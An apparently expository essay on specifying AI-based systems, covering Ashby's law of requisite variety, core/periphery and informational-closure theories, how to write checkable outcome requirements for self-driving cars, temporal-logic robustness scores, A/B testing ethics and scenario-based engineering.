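| 0–3 degrees | 0 degrees | 0–3 degrees |
| 4–7 degrees | 4 degrees | 0–3 degrees |
| 8–11 degrees | 8 degrees | 0–3 degrees |
| 12–15 degrees | 12 degrees | 0–3 degrees |

Four outcomes remain, which is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. No other way of using the same settings would leave fewer. At any one setting, each of the 16 disturbances leads to a different temperature, so that setting can produce a given temperature for only one disturbance. Four settings can produce it for at most four disturbances, so covering all 16 takes at least 16/4 = 4 temperatures. A heater with eight settings, two degrees apart, would reduce the outcomes to two.

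The same reasoning applies to communication. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. That comes to (log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50, or about 6.3 bits a second. Ashby asks the reader to use such a figure to estimate an upper limit on the gusts, traffic and shoals the ship can deal with.

Shadab and colleagues apply the law to the growth of AI systems. If the variety of a system's context keeps increasing while the system's responses stay fixed, the system will eventually be unable to keep its outcomes precise. They conclude that it must acquire new responses by interacting with its context, and that engineers who only add inputs and outputs are addressing a special case.

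### Conditions on the law

Ashby's proof requires that, for any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. Cody and colleagues state the law without this condition. The heater meets it if somebody records the temperature to the degree, but many real systems don't. Full braking stops the car short of a pedestrian 25 m, 30 m or 40 m away. If the only outcomes are "hit" and "not hit", one response handles all three cases.

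Ashby's more general version of the law covers such systems. If each response gives the same outcome for k different disturbances, the minimum outcome variety falls by another log₂ k bits. Suppose the room's owner records temperatures only in bands of four degrees and counts "0 to 3 degrees too cold" as comfortable. Then k is 4, and the minimum is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 bits, so the same four heater settings now give complete control. How much variety a system needs therefore depends on how finely people distinguish outcomes, which the law does not determine.

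Passive protection also reduces the variety a regulator must handle. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which makes many blows and bites equally harmless. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, subtracts a constant for such buffering. A car that slows down beside parked vans gains something similar, because the same braking then protects a child in more of the places where one might appear.

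Low outcome variety also doesn't guarantee success. A car that avoids the pedestrian in 999 of 1,000 encounters has the same outcome variety, about 0.011 bits, as a car that hits the pedestrian in 999 of 1,000. Ashby requires a good regulator to keep a quantity within desired limits as well as close ones, and he assumes throughout his book that somebody has already decided the goal. Making that decision is a large part of writing an outcome-based specification.

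Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options for effective control. Ashby himself wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and concerns only which arrangements of a table are possible. Engineers can use it to reject a design that has too few responses, but not as evidence that specifying outcomes leads to better systems than specifying components.

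### Core and periphery

Cody and colleagues want to keep decomposition where it still works, and they introduce two terms to mark where that is. They compare a system's inputs and outputs at two times, and call the elements that are identical at both times the core and the rest the periphery. For example, a hospital delivery robot might use camera images to drive and stop, and an update a year later might let it call lifts and receive messages from them. Over that year, the camera images and the commands to drive and stop belong to the core, while the lift calls and messages belong to the periphery.

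Their formula is slightly narrower than this description. It defines the periphery as the inputs and outputs present at the later time but absent at the earlier one, so it leaves out anything the system lost. If the update had removed the robot's ability to stop, the periphery as defined by the formula would not include that change.

They think decomposition still applies to the core, because its stability suggests that its input-output relations are stable too, and engineers can write requirements for stable relations. In a neural network, they assign to the core the operations that pass information between layers and send errors back during training, because these work in much the same way whatever the network is for. They put the trained weights and the data in the periphery, because weights that suit one task do not generally suit another. For a simple system, where it is easy to see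 how outputs lead to outcomes, the scheme reduces to ordinary decomposition.

The two terms also allow deductions. Suppose the stable part of the environment produces 4 bits of disturbance, the system holds its outcome constant, and its core can supply only 3 bits of response. If Ashby's condition holds, at least 1 bit must come from the periphery, so the system relies on something that has recently changed. The system's maintainers would want to know that before the next update.

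Shadab and colleagues add an account of how systems adapt, in which new information enters through the periphery and some of it gradually becomes fixed in the core. They find this pattern in biology, where a brain forms new connections within a lifetime while DNA changes over generations, and in thought, where questions come and go more easily than beliefs. These comparisons suggest that the terms can describe many things, but they do not test whether describing a system this way helps anyone build it.

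A detector that a carmaker trains once and never updates is a difficult case for this definition. Nothing about it changes after delivery, so it counts as all core and decomposition should apply. But D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks were hard to specify even though nobody had altered them after training, so a stable part can still behave in ways that no requirement covers. Cody and colleagues place weights in the periphery because they differ between applications, which is a separate matter from whether they change over time.

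### Functional and informational closure

To treat a system as closed, engineers have to decide how much of the world to include in it. In *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) divide a system's surroundings into an inner environment, which engineers model together with the system, and an outer environment, which is everything else. For warehouse robots, the inner environment might include the shelves, floor and staff, while the outer environment might include the roads and the weather. They then define two conditions under which engineers could leave the outer environment out of the model.

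A system and its inner environment are functionally closed when only a minimal set of inputs from outside affects what they do, and their outputs beyond this set do not affect the outside. For example, a warehouse is functionally closed to road traffic if its robots move stock between the same shelves every morning whatever is happening on the roads. Shadab and colleagues say that functional closure differs fundamentally from a feedback control loop. They also concede that it is unrealistic for many engineering applications and that a functionally closed system does not evolve.

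Informational closure is less strict and allows the outside to influence the system. Its definition uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Write S(n) for the state of the system and its inner environment at step n, and E(n) for the state of the outer environment. The system is informationally closed if

I(S(n+1); E(n) | S(n)) = 0

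The vertical bar means "given". Somebody who already knows the system's present state would learn nothing more about its next state by looking outside.

Suppose a lorry sets off each evening with a large or a small load, with equal probability, and the robots may have to clear a space of the right size for it by morning.

| What happens in the warehouse | I(S(n+1); E(n)) | I(S(n+1); E(n) \| S(n)) | Type of closure |
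|---|---|---|---|
| The robots clear the same space every morning | 0 bits | 0 bits | Functional and informational |
| The warehouse computer already holds the order, and the robots clear a matching space | 1 bit | 0 bits | Informational only |
| The load comes as a surprise, and the robots clear a matching space when it arrives | 1 bit | 1 bit | Neither |

In the middle row, the load still determines what the robots do, but the warehouse already contains the relevant information. Shadab and colleagues think this form of closure suits intelligent systems because people expect such systems to predict what their surroundings will do.

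Their information-theoretic version of functional closure, I(S(n+1); E(n)) = 0, is too weak by itself. Suppose a lamp in the warehouse switches between on and off whenever somebody outside presses a button. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and somebody presses the button at random half the time, you can't tell whether the lamp is on afterwards from knowing only whether they pressed it. The mutual information is zero even though somebody outside controls the lamp. Excluding this case requires the team's further statement that the present state supplies all the information in the next one.

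Shadab and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much information a closed system must share with the outside:

I(S(n); E(n)) ≥ H(S(n+1), S(n)) − H(S(n+1), S(n) | E(n))

H is entropy, so the right-hand side is the information that the environment shares with the system's present and next states together. By the chain rule, it equals I(S(n); E(n)) + I(S(n+1); E(n) | S(n)). Informational closure makes the last term zero, which leaves the same quantity on both sides. The inequality therefore restates the definition and doesn't give engineers a separate target. The team leaves the upper limit to the designer, who has to weigh factors such as cost and safety.

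Informational closure is still useful for asking what a model leaves out. A braking car that doesn't measure road grip is not closed, because its next position depends on whether the road is wet and its present state doesn't record that. An engineer who noticed this could add a grip estimate or restrict the car to dry roads. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the engineer would have found a domain assumption that the car needs to check. But calculating the conditional information for a real street would require a lot of data on what happens next, and engineers can find out that wet roads matter in much simpler ways.

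### An experiment with ResNet-50

Shadab and colleagues (2025) looked for a core and a periphery in an image classifier. They trained ResNet-50 for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They then retrained the same network for 40 epochs on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, to represent a change of context. At each epoch they recorded the weights of the network's fully connected part, which uses the features found in an image to choose its class.

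They subtracted the weights at several stages of retraining from the weights at the end of the first training run, and plotted the differences with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. A central region differed little between epochs, while other parts shifted. They also calculated each layer's entropy, which changed very little in at least three layers and most in the middle layers. The team interprets the stable layers as core and the others as periphery, and concludes that such patterns appear even in very simple intelligent systems.

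Retraining almost any network would probably change some layers more than others, so the result is only weak evidence for this theory. The paper reports no control run, such as retraining on CIFAR-10 with a different seed, which could have shown how much of the pattern came from the new images. The entropy is also a doubtful measure of stability. The team took each layer's singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, scaled them to add up to one, and calculated the entropy from the result. Doubling every number in the matrix would leave this entropy unchanged, so the weights can change while the entropy stays steady.

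More importantly for the case for outcomes, the experiment does not assess them. The paper does not report how accurately the network classified images before or after retraining, let alone what happened when anybody used it. The experiment also lacks the closed loop that motivates the theory, because CIFAR-100 is a fixed set of images and the network could not influence its inputs. Shadab and colleagues fairly call the experiment an illustration and say that they did not set out to assess the practical value of modelling the layers in this way.

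### From scenarios to outcomes

In a March 2024 talk, also titled *Closed System Precepts in Systems Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Shadab said that moving from scenario-based to outcome-based engineering was "worth exploring" as a way to build intelligent systems that can grow while keeping a well-defined scope. She argued that an intelligent system's set of states keeps changing and that the system is exceptionally sensitive to changes in its environment, so engineers have to describe more and more boundary conditions. She expects the closed-systems framework to reduce the number of use cases they must model.

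The talk distinguishes input-output problems from outcome-based problems. An input-output problem arises when a system learns to accept more kinds of input or to perform a function better. An outcome-based problem arises when a system learns to achieve an existing outcome in a new context, or decides to pursue a new outcome. For outcome-based problems, a list of scenarios written before delivery may describe contexts in which the system no longer operates.

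The arithmetic supports her concern. SMIRK's 616 scenarios for each of eight figures add up to 4,928. Repeating them on wet roads would double the number, and repeating that larger set at three light levels would bring it to 29,568. Each additional condition multiplies the total. Engineers can sample from the combinations instead of running them all, but they have to argue that the sample is good enough.

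An outcome requirement avoids much of this writing, because a limit on the collision rate stays the same length however many kinds of weather the car may meet. But the weather still affects whether the car meets the limit, so anyone checking it needs evidence from wet roads and dark streets as well as dry, bright ones. The evidence, rather than the list of requirements, then has to cover the variety of conditions. This may be a good trade if the car drives enough in all these conditions for engineers to observe the results, but not if they need an answer before the first car goes on sale.

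The talk lists a paper, *From Scenario-based to Outcome-based Engineering in SE4AI*, as submitted to a journal. It does not seem to have been published under that title, and Shadab and colleagues do not cite it in 2025. The fourth paper in the dissertation is on a related topic. According to Shadab's abstract, that paper offers frameworks for drawing the boundary between a closed system and its environment while accounting for stakeholder requirements. It also applies both types of closure to a hypothetical example, focusing on scope and scale.

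The published theory includes no procedure for writing an outcome requirement. Engineers would still have to decide which results count, how often each may occur, who records them and when there is enough evidence. The 2025 paper suggests that buyers could specify in supplier contracts how open or closed each module should be, but it does not try to work out how.

Shadab acknowledges that the work lacks empirical evidence from real intelligent systems, needs new measurement techniques, and has not settled what to measure. She also considers the mathematics still too abstract for engineering applications. Her last reservation, that AI systems were not yet intelligent enough to test the ideas, has applied much less since 2024, because software agents now carry out long tasks on files and websites that they change as they go. Cody and colleagues had already asked in 2022 for a point-by-point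 comparison with traditional methods, which would bear most directly on whether engineers should switch. The team's 2023 and 2025 papers do not provide one.

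## How is an outcome written so that it can be checked?

Two people with the same accident records could disagree about whether a car meets the outcome "the car should be safe for pedestrians". *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a textbook chapter on products with learned parts, suggests testing such wording by imagining that a developer has to convince a judge that the product met its goal, and that an independent party repeats the measurement. To pass this test, an outcome requirement has to specify the event or state it concerns, the population and operating conditions, the measure, a threshold or comparator, the period, the required confidence, and any unacceptable side effects.

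### From a wish to a requirement

The writer of an outcome first has to replace "safe" with an event that somebody can count, such as a death, an injury or any contact between car and pedestrian. The choice of event can decide whether a car passes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison between human drivers and Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, over 7.1 million miles of Waymo's driving. The taxis' rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate, but their rate of police-reported crashes was only 55% lower. If a city had required at most a third of the human rate, the taxis would have passed on injuries, at 20%, and failed on police reports, at 45%. For the example car, the event is any contact with a pedestrian while the car is moving, regardless of fault. This excludes people who walk into a stationary car and avoids an argument about blame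 after every collision.

The requirement should also state which cars it covers and the conditions they drive in. Suppose a car hits pedestrians 0.5 times per 10 million km on dry roads and 3 times on wet ones. If a tenth of its driving is on wet roads, its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75, which is within a limit of one. In a rainier city with 30% wet driving, the same car has a rate of 1.25 and fails. A requirement should therefore fix the mix of conditions or set a limit for each. Otherwise, a builder could meet it by driving mostly in good weather. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar rule in RAVE, a checklist for studies of automated driving. Researchers should match crash counts to the distance driven and account for geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain.

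The measure is the number of contacts divided by the distance driven. Without the distance, a rising count may only mean that there are more cars on the road. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) plots both the monthly count and the rate per mile for automated vehicles. The count rose very slightly while the rate fell, although chance could easily explain either trend (p = 0.775 and p = 0.274). The paper also urges caution about its average of 1.67 incidents per million miles, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions but the miles only from California, which pushes the rate up.

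The builder also has to describe how it collects the data. The car's own recordings are not enough, since a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may also fail to detect the contact. An independent reviewer could compare the recordings with police, hospital and insurance records.

A threshold can be a fixed number or a comparison, such as with human drivers on the same streets. A comparison also needs to specify which human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving. Claims for bodily injury were 92% less frequent than for all drivers, and 90% less frequent than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. These figures imply that the newest cars had about a fifth fewer such claims than cars in general, because 8% of the rate for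 all drivers equals 10% of the rate for drivers of the newest cars. A car slightly safer than average could therefore pass a comparison with all drivers but fail one with drivers of the newest cars.

The period matters because seasons and software change. Twelve months cover every season, but if a major update arrives halfway through, the evidence is about two different products, so the requirement should specify whether the count starts again. It also has to specify the required confidence, which determines how much driving is enough. A car with no contacts in its first 1,000 km has a measured rate of zero, but that is almost no evidence about whether it meets a limit set per 10 million km. The requirement should also specify whether the builder must show that the rate is below the limit or a regulator must show that it is above, because neither can do so with little data.

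The last element is a limit on side effects, here needless braking and refused trips. With invented numbers, the wish becomes:

> In any twelve months, cars driving themselves within their operational design domain, on urban streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, shall have no more than one contact with a pedestrian per 10 million km while the car is moving, whoever is at fault. This limit applies separately to wet and dry roads. The builder shall show this with 95% confidence from the cars' recordings and from police, hospital and insurance records, which an independent reviewer shall check. The count starts again after any change to the software that controls braking or steering. Over the same period, other vehicles shall rear-end these cars no more often per kilometre than they rear-end human-driven cars less than five years old on the same streets. The cars shall complete at least 98%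 of the trips that passengers request within the domain.

This version improves on the original sentence because people can argue about every number in it. Restarting the count may be impractical, since a builder that updates its software every month might never accumulate enough driving.

### Specifying the whole system precisely

The finished requirement doesn't mention the detector. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed this kind of specification in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. They work in formal methods, which use mathematics to specify systems and prove things about them. A formal verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, Φ, and checks whether the system satisfies Φ in that environment. Φ corresponds roughly to R in Zave and Jackson's relation.

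Seshia and colleagues argue that engineers should state precisely what the whole system must do, or at least what a larger part containing the learned component must do. The component itself may not need a formal specification. In their example, a moving car must keep a minimum distance from any object. The learned component, a detector, gets only a "likely" specification, which a program can infer from examples of behaviour. Engineers use this specification to test the detector, but they judge the car by the distance requirement. They can also work backwards from that requirement to find which of the detector's errors matter.

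Part of the original difficulty returns when engineers choose the minimum distance. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3 m lane has only 0.6 m of the lane free on each side, so a rule to stay 2 m from every object would stop it beside most parked vans. Engineers could require more room for people than for vans, but applying that rule means telling people from vans.

In a simulator, measuring the car's distance from pedestrians is easy because the program placed them there. On a real street, the car needs sensors to check Φ, as Seshia and colleagues point out. If the check uses the same detector that the car drives with, a pedestrian the detector misses leaves no distance to record, and the log shows no violation even if the car passed too close. Separate sensors, or people who review a sample of recordings, can catch such misses. Specifying the outcome still makes checking easier, because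 people can usually agree whether a car passed within 2 m of somebody.

### Scoring a drive with temporal logic

A program can also score how well a drive meets a distance rule. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. It writes "always" as G and "eventually" as F. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian, the rule "distance always exceeds 2 m" is

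G (d > 2)

The score is called robustness. For a single comparison such as "distance is at least 2 m", *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines it as the value minus the threshold. For "always", it is the smallest such difference over time, and for "eventually", the largest. Suppose a car records distances of 9, 6, 3.5 and 4 m:

min(9 − 2, 6 − 2, 3.5 − 2, 4 − 2) = min(7, 4, 1.5, 2) = 1.5

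The car kept the rule with 1.5 m to spare. If the third distance had been 1.6 m, the robustness would have been −0.4, where the minus sign indicates a violation. A search program can use these scores to find conditions that bring the car closer to a violation, whereas a plain "pass" doesn't show which of two drives came closer.

The score covers only the moments measured. A car at 20 km/h travels 2.8 m in half a second, so readings taken half a second apart could miss a violation. Delays also matter, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes robustness in space from robustness in time, which concerns how well a result holds when events happen early or late. Both kinds of score describe a single drive, so a requirement on a fleet must also specify how often the score may fall below zero.

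In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalized 19 driving objectives, many of them in this logic. Their score for clearance from pedestrians is robustness with the sign reversed, which is the largest shortfall at any moment. For clearance from other vehicles, they also tried adding up the shortfalls. The choice between the largest shortfall and the total can change which car scores better. Suppose the rule requires 2 m of clearance, and one car comes within 1.2 m of another vehicle for a single reading, while a second car stays 1.7 m away for four readings. The first car does worse on the largest shortfall, with 0.8 m against 0.3 m, but the second does worse on the total, with 1.2 m against 0.8 m.

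Chang and colleagues compared their rules with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths and found 81.0% agreement. Adding up the shortfalls changed which path the rules ranked higher in only six pairs, and agreement fell to 80.9%. Checking whether the centre of the car, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road changed the ranking in 69 pairs, but agreement fell only to 79.0%. Overall agreement can therefore stay nearly the same when many individual rankings change.

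They also rank the rules, because a car may have to break one to keep another. In a scene with several pedestrians close to the car, under their default ranking the car would swerve to regain clearance, but most people preferred it to hold its course. A requirement that limits several outcomes also needs a ranking, and the right order may depend on the situation.

### Outcomes without a context

SureshKumar and Kannan (2026), in *A Formal Theory on Problem Space as a Semantic World Model*, make the situation part of the definition of an outcome. They define an operational context as the inputs from the environment together with the interactions that occur under those inputs. An outcome is a statement that is true or false in such a context:

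outcome: context → {true, false}

A desired outcome supports a stakeholder's goal, and people can observe it from outside the system. A statement of the outcome is true or false only in a given context.

An imagined conversation between a stakeholder and an engineer illustrates how to write an outcome that can be checked. The stakeholder wants a system to support some goal "when scenario X occurs". The engineer asks which observable fact would count as success, then turns X into explicit conditions. When the stakeholder suggests writing "System A should achieve Outcome Y" as a requirement, the engineer objects that this wording implies Y holds in general.

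By this standard, "the car shall not hit pedestrians" is either unfinished or applies even on black ice and to people who fall from bridges. No builder can meet the second version, so the builder and the buyer will each assume some exceptions, and may discover only after an accident that they assumed different ones. The requirement can be checked once its context is stated. The braking car from the earlier example stops for the child on a dry road but not on a wet one. A scenario supplies such a context, so an outcome requirement needs at least some of what a scenario contains. A fleet requirement covers many contexts, and engineers have to add how often each occurs, because the theory uses only true and false values.

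SureshKumar and Kannan also offer a theorem about reusing evidence. If the interactions that settle an outcome are the same in two contexts, the outcome has the same truth value in both, so engineers need not test it twice. The theorem accounts for which interactions occur but not for how strong they are. For example, tyres grip the road in both wet and dry weather, yet the braking car stops in time only in the dry. To rely on the theorem, engineers would have to treat different amounts of grip as different interactions.

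The theory doesn't supply the other elements of a requirement either. In the paper's traffic-light example, the desired outcome is "Safe traffic flow and rules maintained", which has no countable event or threshold.

### Target metrics and tests on users

Some software companies already give their teams outcomes to achieve, though in a looser sense. *It Takes Three to Tango* (Bosch, Olsson and Crnkovic, 2018) draws on seven years of research with online companies and makers of embedded systems, such as cars and cameras with software inside. It describes requirement-driven development, in which a team builds what product managers specify. The paper contrasts this with outcome-driven development, where the team gets a number to improve, such as the share of visitors who buy something, and tries different solutions.

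The team usually runs an A/B test, in which some users get one version of a feature and others get another. If the team assigns the versions at random, a holiday or a price change should affect both groups about equally. This makes the comparison much more reliable than one with last year's sales, or with human drivers who use different roads.

Bosch and colleagues recommend requirement-driven development for features that regulations require, that match a competitor's, or that are standard for the type of product. They recommend outcome-driven development for frequently used features, innovation and untested ideas about what customers value. They base this advice on interviews, workshops and meetings, and do not measure whether companies that follow it do better. The companies found it hard to agree on metrics, and their experiments tended to support small improvements, with little effect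 on larger decisions. A target that only calls for improvement is also weaker than an outcome requirement. Raising sales from 2.0% to 2.1% of visits is progress, but the target does not specify how much improvement is enough or which side effects are unacceptable.

People also disagree about the method's name. *Increasing Diversity in Software Product Planning and Development Approaches*, from ISPMA, an association for software product managers, calls it "data-analysis-driven" because outcomes can also guide teams that work from requirements. In a Bits&Chips column, Bosch recommends that teams treat each requirement as a hypothesis and quantify its intended effect.

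*Integration of requirement-driven and outcome-driven development*, from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends combining the two approaches to reduce ethical risk, because developers then aim for ethical outcomes as well as requirements. For example, a carmaker could set fixed braking requirements and let teams experiment with passenger comfort within those limits. The disadvantage it lists is that the more complex process takes extra effort. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) adds that teams should keep checking whether a system brings the intended benefits and behaves appropriately in its situation.

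Whether an experiment on users is acceptable depends mainly on what happens to the people who get the worse version. Any harm should be small and reversible, and both versions should already meet the safety requirements. The people affected should also have agreed to take part, and the team should be able to detect problems and switch back quickly. The project page for *A/B test driven Systems Engineering*, at Chalmers University in Sweden, describes a plan that comes close to meeting these conditions. Volvo Cars intended to start with climate control in about ten company cars that employees drove. The team would still need to rule out any version that lets the windscreen mist up.

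A test of two braking thresholds on public roads would fail these conditions. Pedestrians have not agreed to it and can't opt out, and the team would learn which threshold was worse from the number of people hit. Engineers can instead compare the thresholds in a simulator or on a test track, or run the new software in the background without letting it control the car. In *Outdated belief #8*, Bosch is surprised by how many people in embedded-systems companies resist A/B testing. Resistance is reasonable for brakes but makes little sense for features such as menus and seat heating.

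### How far from the system should the outcome be?

Engineers can set an outcome requirement close to the car or far away from it.

| Outcome | How soon evidence arrives | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| The car keeps 2 m from pedestrians | On most urban trips | How pedestrians move |
| The car touches no pedestrian | After a great deal of driving | How pedestrians move |
| The car injures no pedestrian | After even more driving | Also the pedestrian's age and health |
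| Fewer pedestrians die in the city | After years | Also other drivers, street design and hospitals |

Outcomes near the top are easier to measure and to attribute to the car, while those near the bottom are closer to what people want. Distance, for example, can be misleading because a car that passes somebody at 1.5 m at walking pace in a car park breaks the rule harmlessly, while one that passes at 2.1 m at 50 km/h keeps it. Chang and colleagues base their collision score on kinetic energy so that it reflects injury more closely. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a contact at 40 km/h scores about four times as badly as a similar one at 20 km/h.

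An outcome can also be so close to the system that it is really an output. SureshKumar and Kannan count both a traffic light's change of colour and cars stopping at red as external outcomes. A specification that required only the colour change would be an ordinary output requirement.

Software teams face the same choice. *Setting and Measuring Goals* separates the goals of a model, its users, the product and the organization, and shows how they can conflict. In one example, a company sells a legal chatbot to lawyers who hope to attract clients. A better language model answers more questions completely. This pleases visitors, but fewer of them need a lawyer, so the lawyers may become less satisfied with the chatbot. The chapter also mentions a hotel booking service where better models often failed to increase bookings. These changes would have counted as successes under a requirement on model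 accuracy.

The binding requirement should probably concern the furthest downstream outcome that the builder still largely controls and that people can measure within the period. For the example car, that is contact with pedestrians. A city should track its pedestrian deaths, but it can't fairly hold one carmaker responsible for the total. The car's distances from pedestrians are useful as what the chapter calls leading indicators, which are easily measured quantities expected to go along with later success. Engineers need to keep checking that small distances go along with contacts, especially if the builder's reward depends on the distances, because the builder then has a reason to improve only those.

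## How does scenario-based engineering work?

People can check an outcome only in a stated context, which they usually describe as a scenario. Engineers also use scenarios for other purposes, so the word has many definitions. *Literature Review to Collect Conceptual Variables of Scenario Methods* (Baek, Cho and colleagues, 2022) searched 1,071 publications, examined 100 of them closely, and defined a scenario roughly as a coherent course of events in a particular context, described for a purpose. The purpose may be to find out what a system should do, to program it or to test it.

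### Scenarios that reveal requirements

People can discover missing requirements by talking through a story about a system in use. Suppose an engineer and a road safety officer discuss the case of the child behind the parked van. One asks what the car should do if the child stops halfway across, and they realise that nobody has decided. A use case applies the same method to ordinary operation by listing the steps a user takes to reach a goal with the system.

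Sutcliffe, in *On the inevitable intertwining of Systems and Software Requirements*, gives a reason for working this way. He doubts that anyone can show D, S ⊨ R for a large system that involves people. Engineers would have to know every fact about the world that could affect R, including how people will behave, which they can predict only roughly. The world also changes while they work, and users often can't agree on what they want until they see a design.

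In Sutcliffe's example of a naval ship, the customer can state the ship's speed as a number, such as 33 knots in normal seas, but may state other requirements as scenarios, like landing 150 fully equipped troops on a coast without a harbour. Designers who work through the landing have to ask how high the waves are and how long it may take, and each answer may add a requirement. To find more scenarios, Sutcliffe suggests studying past incidents with similar systems and looking for obstacles to what the system should achieve, for which he cites work by Potts and others from 1994. *Towards Integrating Scenario-Based Requirements Engineering for Autonomous Vehicle Systems* proposes a similar process for cars, in which engineers identify, analyse and validate scenarios, then refine them repeatedly.

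### Scenarios that run as a program

Engineers usually translate scenarios into requirements and then into code, but in scenario-based modelling the computer executes the scenarios themselves. The idea grew out of message sequence charts, which diagram the messages that parts of a system exchange over time. Live sequence charts, which Werner Damm and David Harel introduced in 2001, can also show what must happen and what must never happen. This made the diagrams precise enough for a computer to execute.

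*On Augmenting Scenario-Based Modeling with Generative AI* (Harel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a water tank with a hot tap and a cold tap to explain a later version. Each scenario is a small rule that can request an event, wait for one or block one. When the water is low, one rule requests AddHot three times and another requests AddCold three times. A third rule keeps the temperature steady by blocking whichever event has just happened until the other follows.

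| Hot-water rule | Cold-water rule | Alternation rule | Event selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for WaterLow | Waits for WaterLow | Blocks nothing | WaterLow |
| Requests AddHot | Requests AddCold | Blocks nothing | AddHot |
| Requests AddHot | Requests AddCold | Blocks AddHot | AddCold |
| Requests AddHot | Requests AddCold | Blocks AddCold | AddHot |

At every step, the program selects an event that at least one rule requests and no rule blocks. In the present state q, it selects from R(q) − B(q), where R(q) is the set of requested events and B(q) is the set of blocked ones. When several events qualify, as in the second row, it may choose at random, take turns or look ahead to avoid trouble. The alternation rule reduces the number of possible orders for the three AddHot and three AddCold events from 20 to two.

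The engineer who adds the alternation rule doesn't have to edit the other two, but the rules can still interact badly. If someone later deletes the cold-water rule, the hot-water rule requests AddHot again after the first AddHot, the alternation rule blocks it until AddCold occurs, and no rule requests AddCold. The system is deadlocked and the tank stays low, although each remaining rule is correct on its own. Scenario-based modelling therefore divides a system into behaviours instead of components, and engineers still have to check how they combine. Each tap rule has four states, so the two together have 16, and every further rule multiplies that number. A program can search all the combinations in a small model for deadlocks.

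Harel and colleagues had ChatGPT write the rules for the tank from plain English descriptions, and the rules were correct. They recommend checking every generated rule with tests and automated proofs. If a rule is wrong, the engineer should correct the English description and generate the rule again, so that the description and the program still match.

Running scenarios can also expose contradictions in requirements before anyone builds the system. *Iterative and Scenario-based Requirements Specification in a System of Systems Context* (Wiecher, Greenyer and colleagues, 2021) models a travel app for electric cars that relies on services from several companies. One scenario obtains a route and asks the app to optimise it. Another blocks the optimisation until the charging station operator has sent the stations' locations. Each company can describe its own service in more detail, and the engineers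 can run all the scenarios together to check whether they are still consistent.

This approach needs named events, such as AddHot. An engineer could write a rule that blocks "accelerate" whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, but the rule would not help if the detector missed the pedestrian. For systems with learned components, engineers mostly use scenarios as tests.

### Describing the road in layers

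Carmakers used to show that driver assistance was safe by driving many test kilometres. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, consider this too expensive for highly automated cars and propose deliberately choosing which situations to test. Scenarios also let engineers test the whole car. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) repeats the common criticism that many earlier methods for autonomous systems stress individual components.

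To choose situations systematically, engineers need a consistent way to describe them. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) divides the setting into six layers. The last column of this table applies the layers to the example of the child behind the van.

| Layer | Typical contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | Straight street, 50 km/h limit |
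| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, street lamps | Houses on both sides |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles and people, moving or not | Car, parked van, child |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, state of the road surface | Daylight, dry asphalt |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights, radio messages | None |

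Some of the rules are surprising. A tree belongs to layer 4 while it is falling and to layer 3 once it lies on the road. A traffic light belongs to layer 1, but its current colour belongs to layer 6. Fixed rules are useful because earlier versions, which had four or five layers, classified the same things differently. With a shared scheme, two teams can tell whether they have tested the same situation. They can also leave out layers that a test does not need. For example, a test of the planning software may not need buildings or weather, although a test of the detector does.

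Scholtes and colleagues deliberately exclude goals and expected behaviour from the model, so it describes what is on the street but not what the car should do there.

### From words to ranges to single values

Menzel and colleagues defined three levels of scenario because engineers need different things from a scenario at different stages. Functional scenarios use ordinary language, which experts need to discuss hazards. Logical scenarios give ranges of numbers, which developers need to write technical requirements. Concrete scenarios give the exact values testers need to repeat a test.

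Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took a case with a hesitating pedestrian through all three levels.

| Level | The hesitating pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates on the way |
| Logical | The pedestrian starts 7 to 15 s after the car, walks 4 to 7 m and then hesitates for 1 to 3 s |
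| Concrete | The pedestrian starts after 10.54 s, walks 4.50 m and then hesitates for 2.67 s |

Everything else was fixed, including the starting positions and the walking speed, which was 1 m/s. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios.

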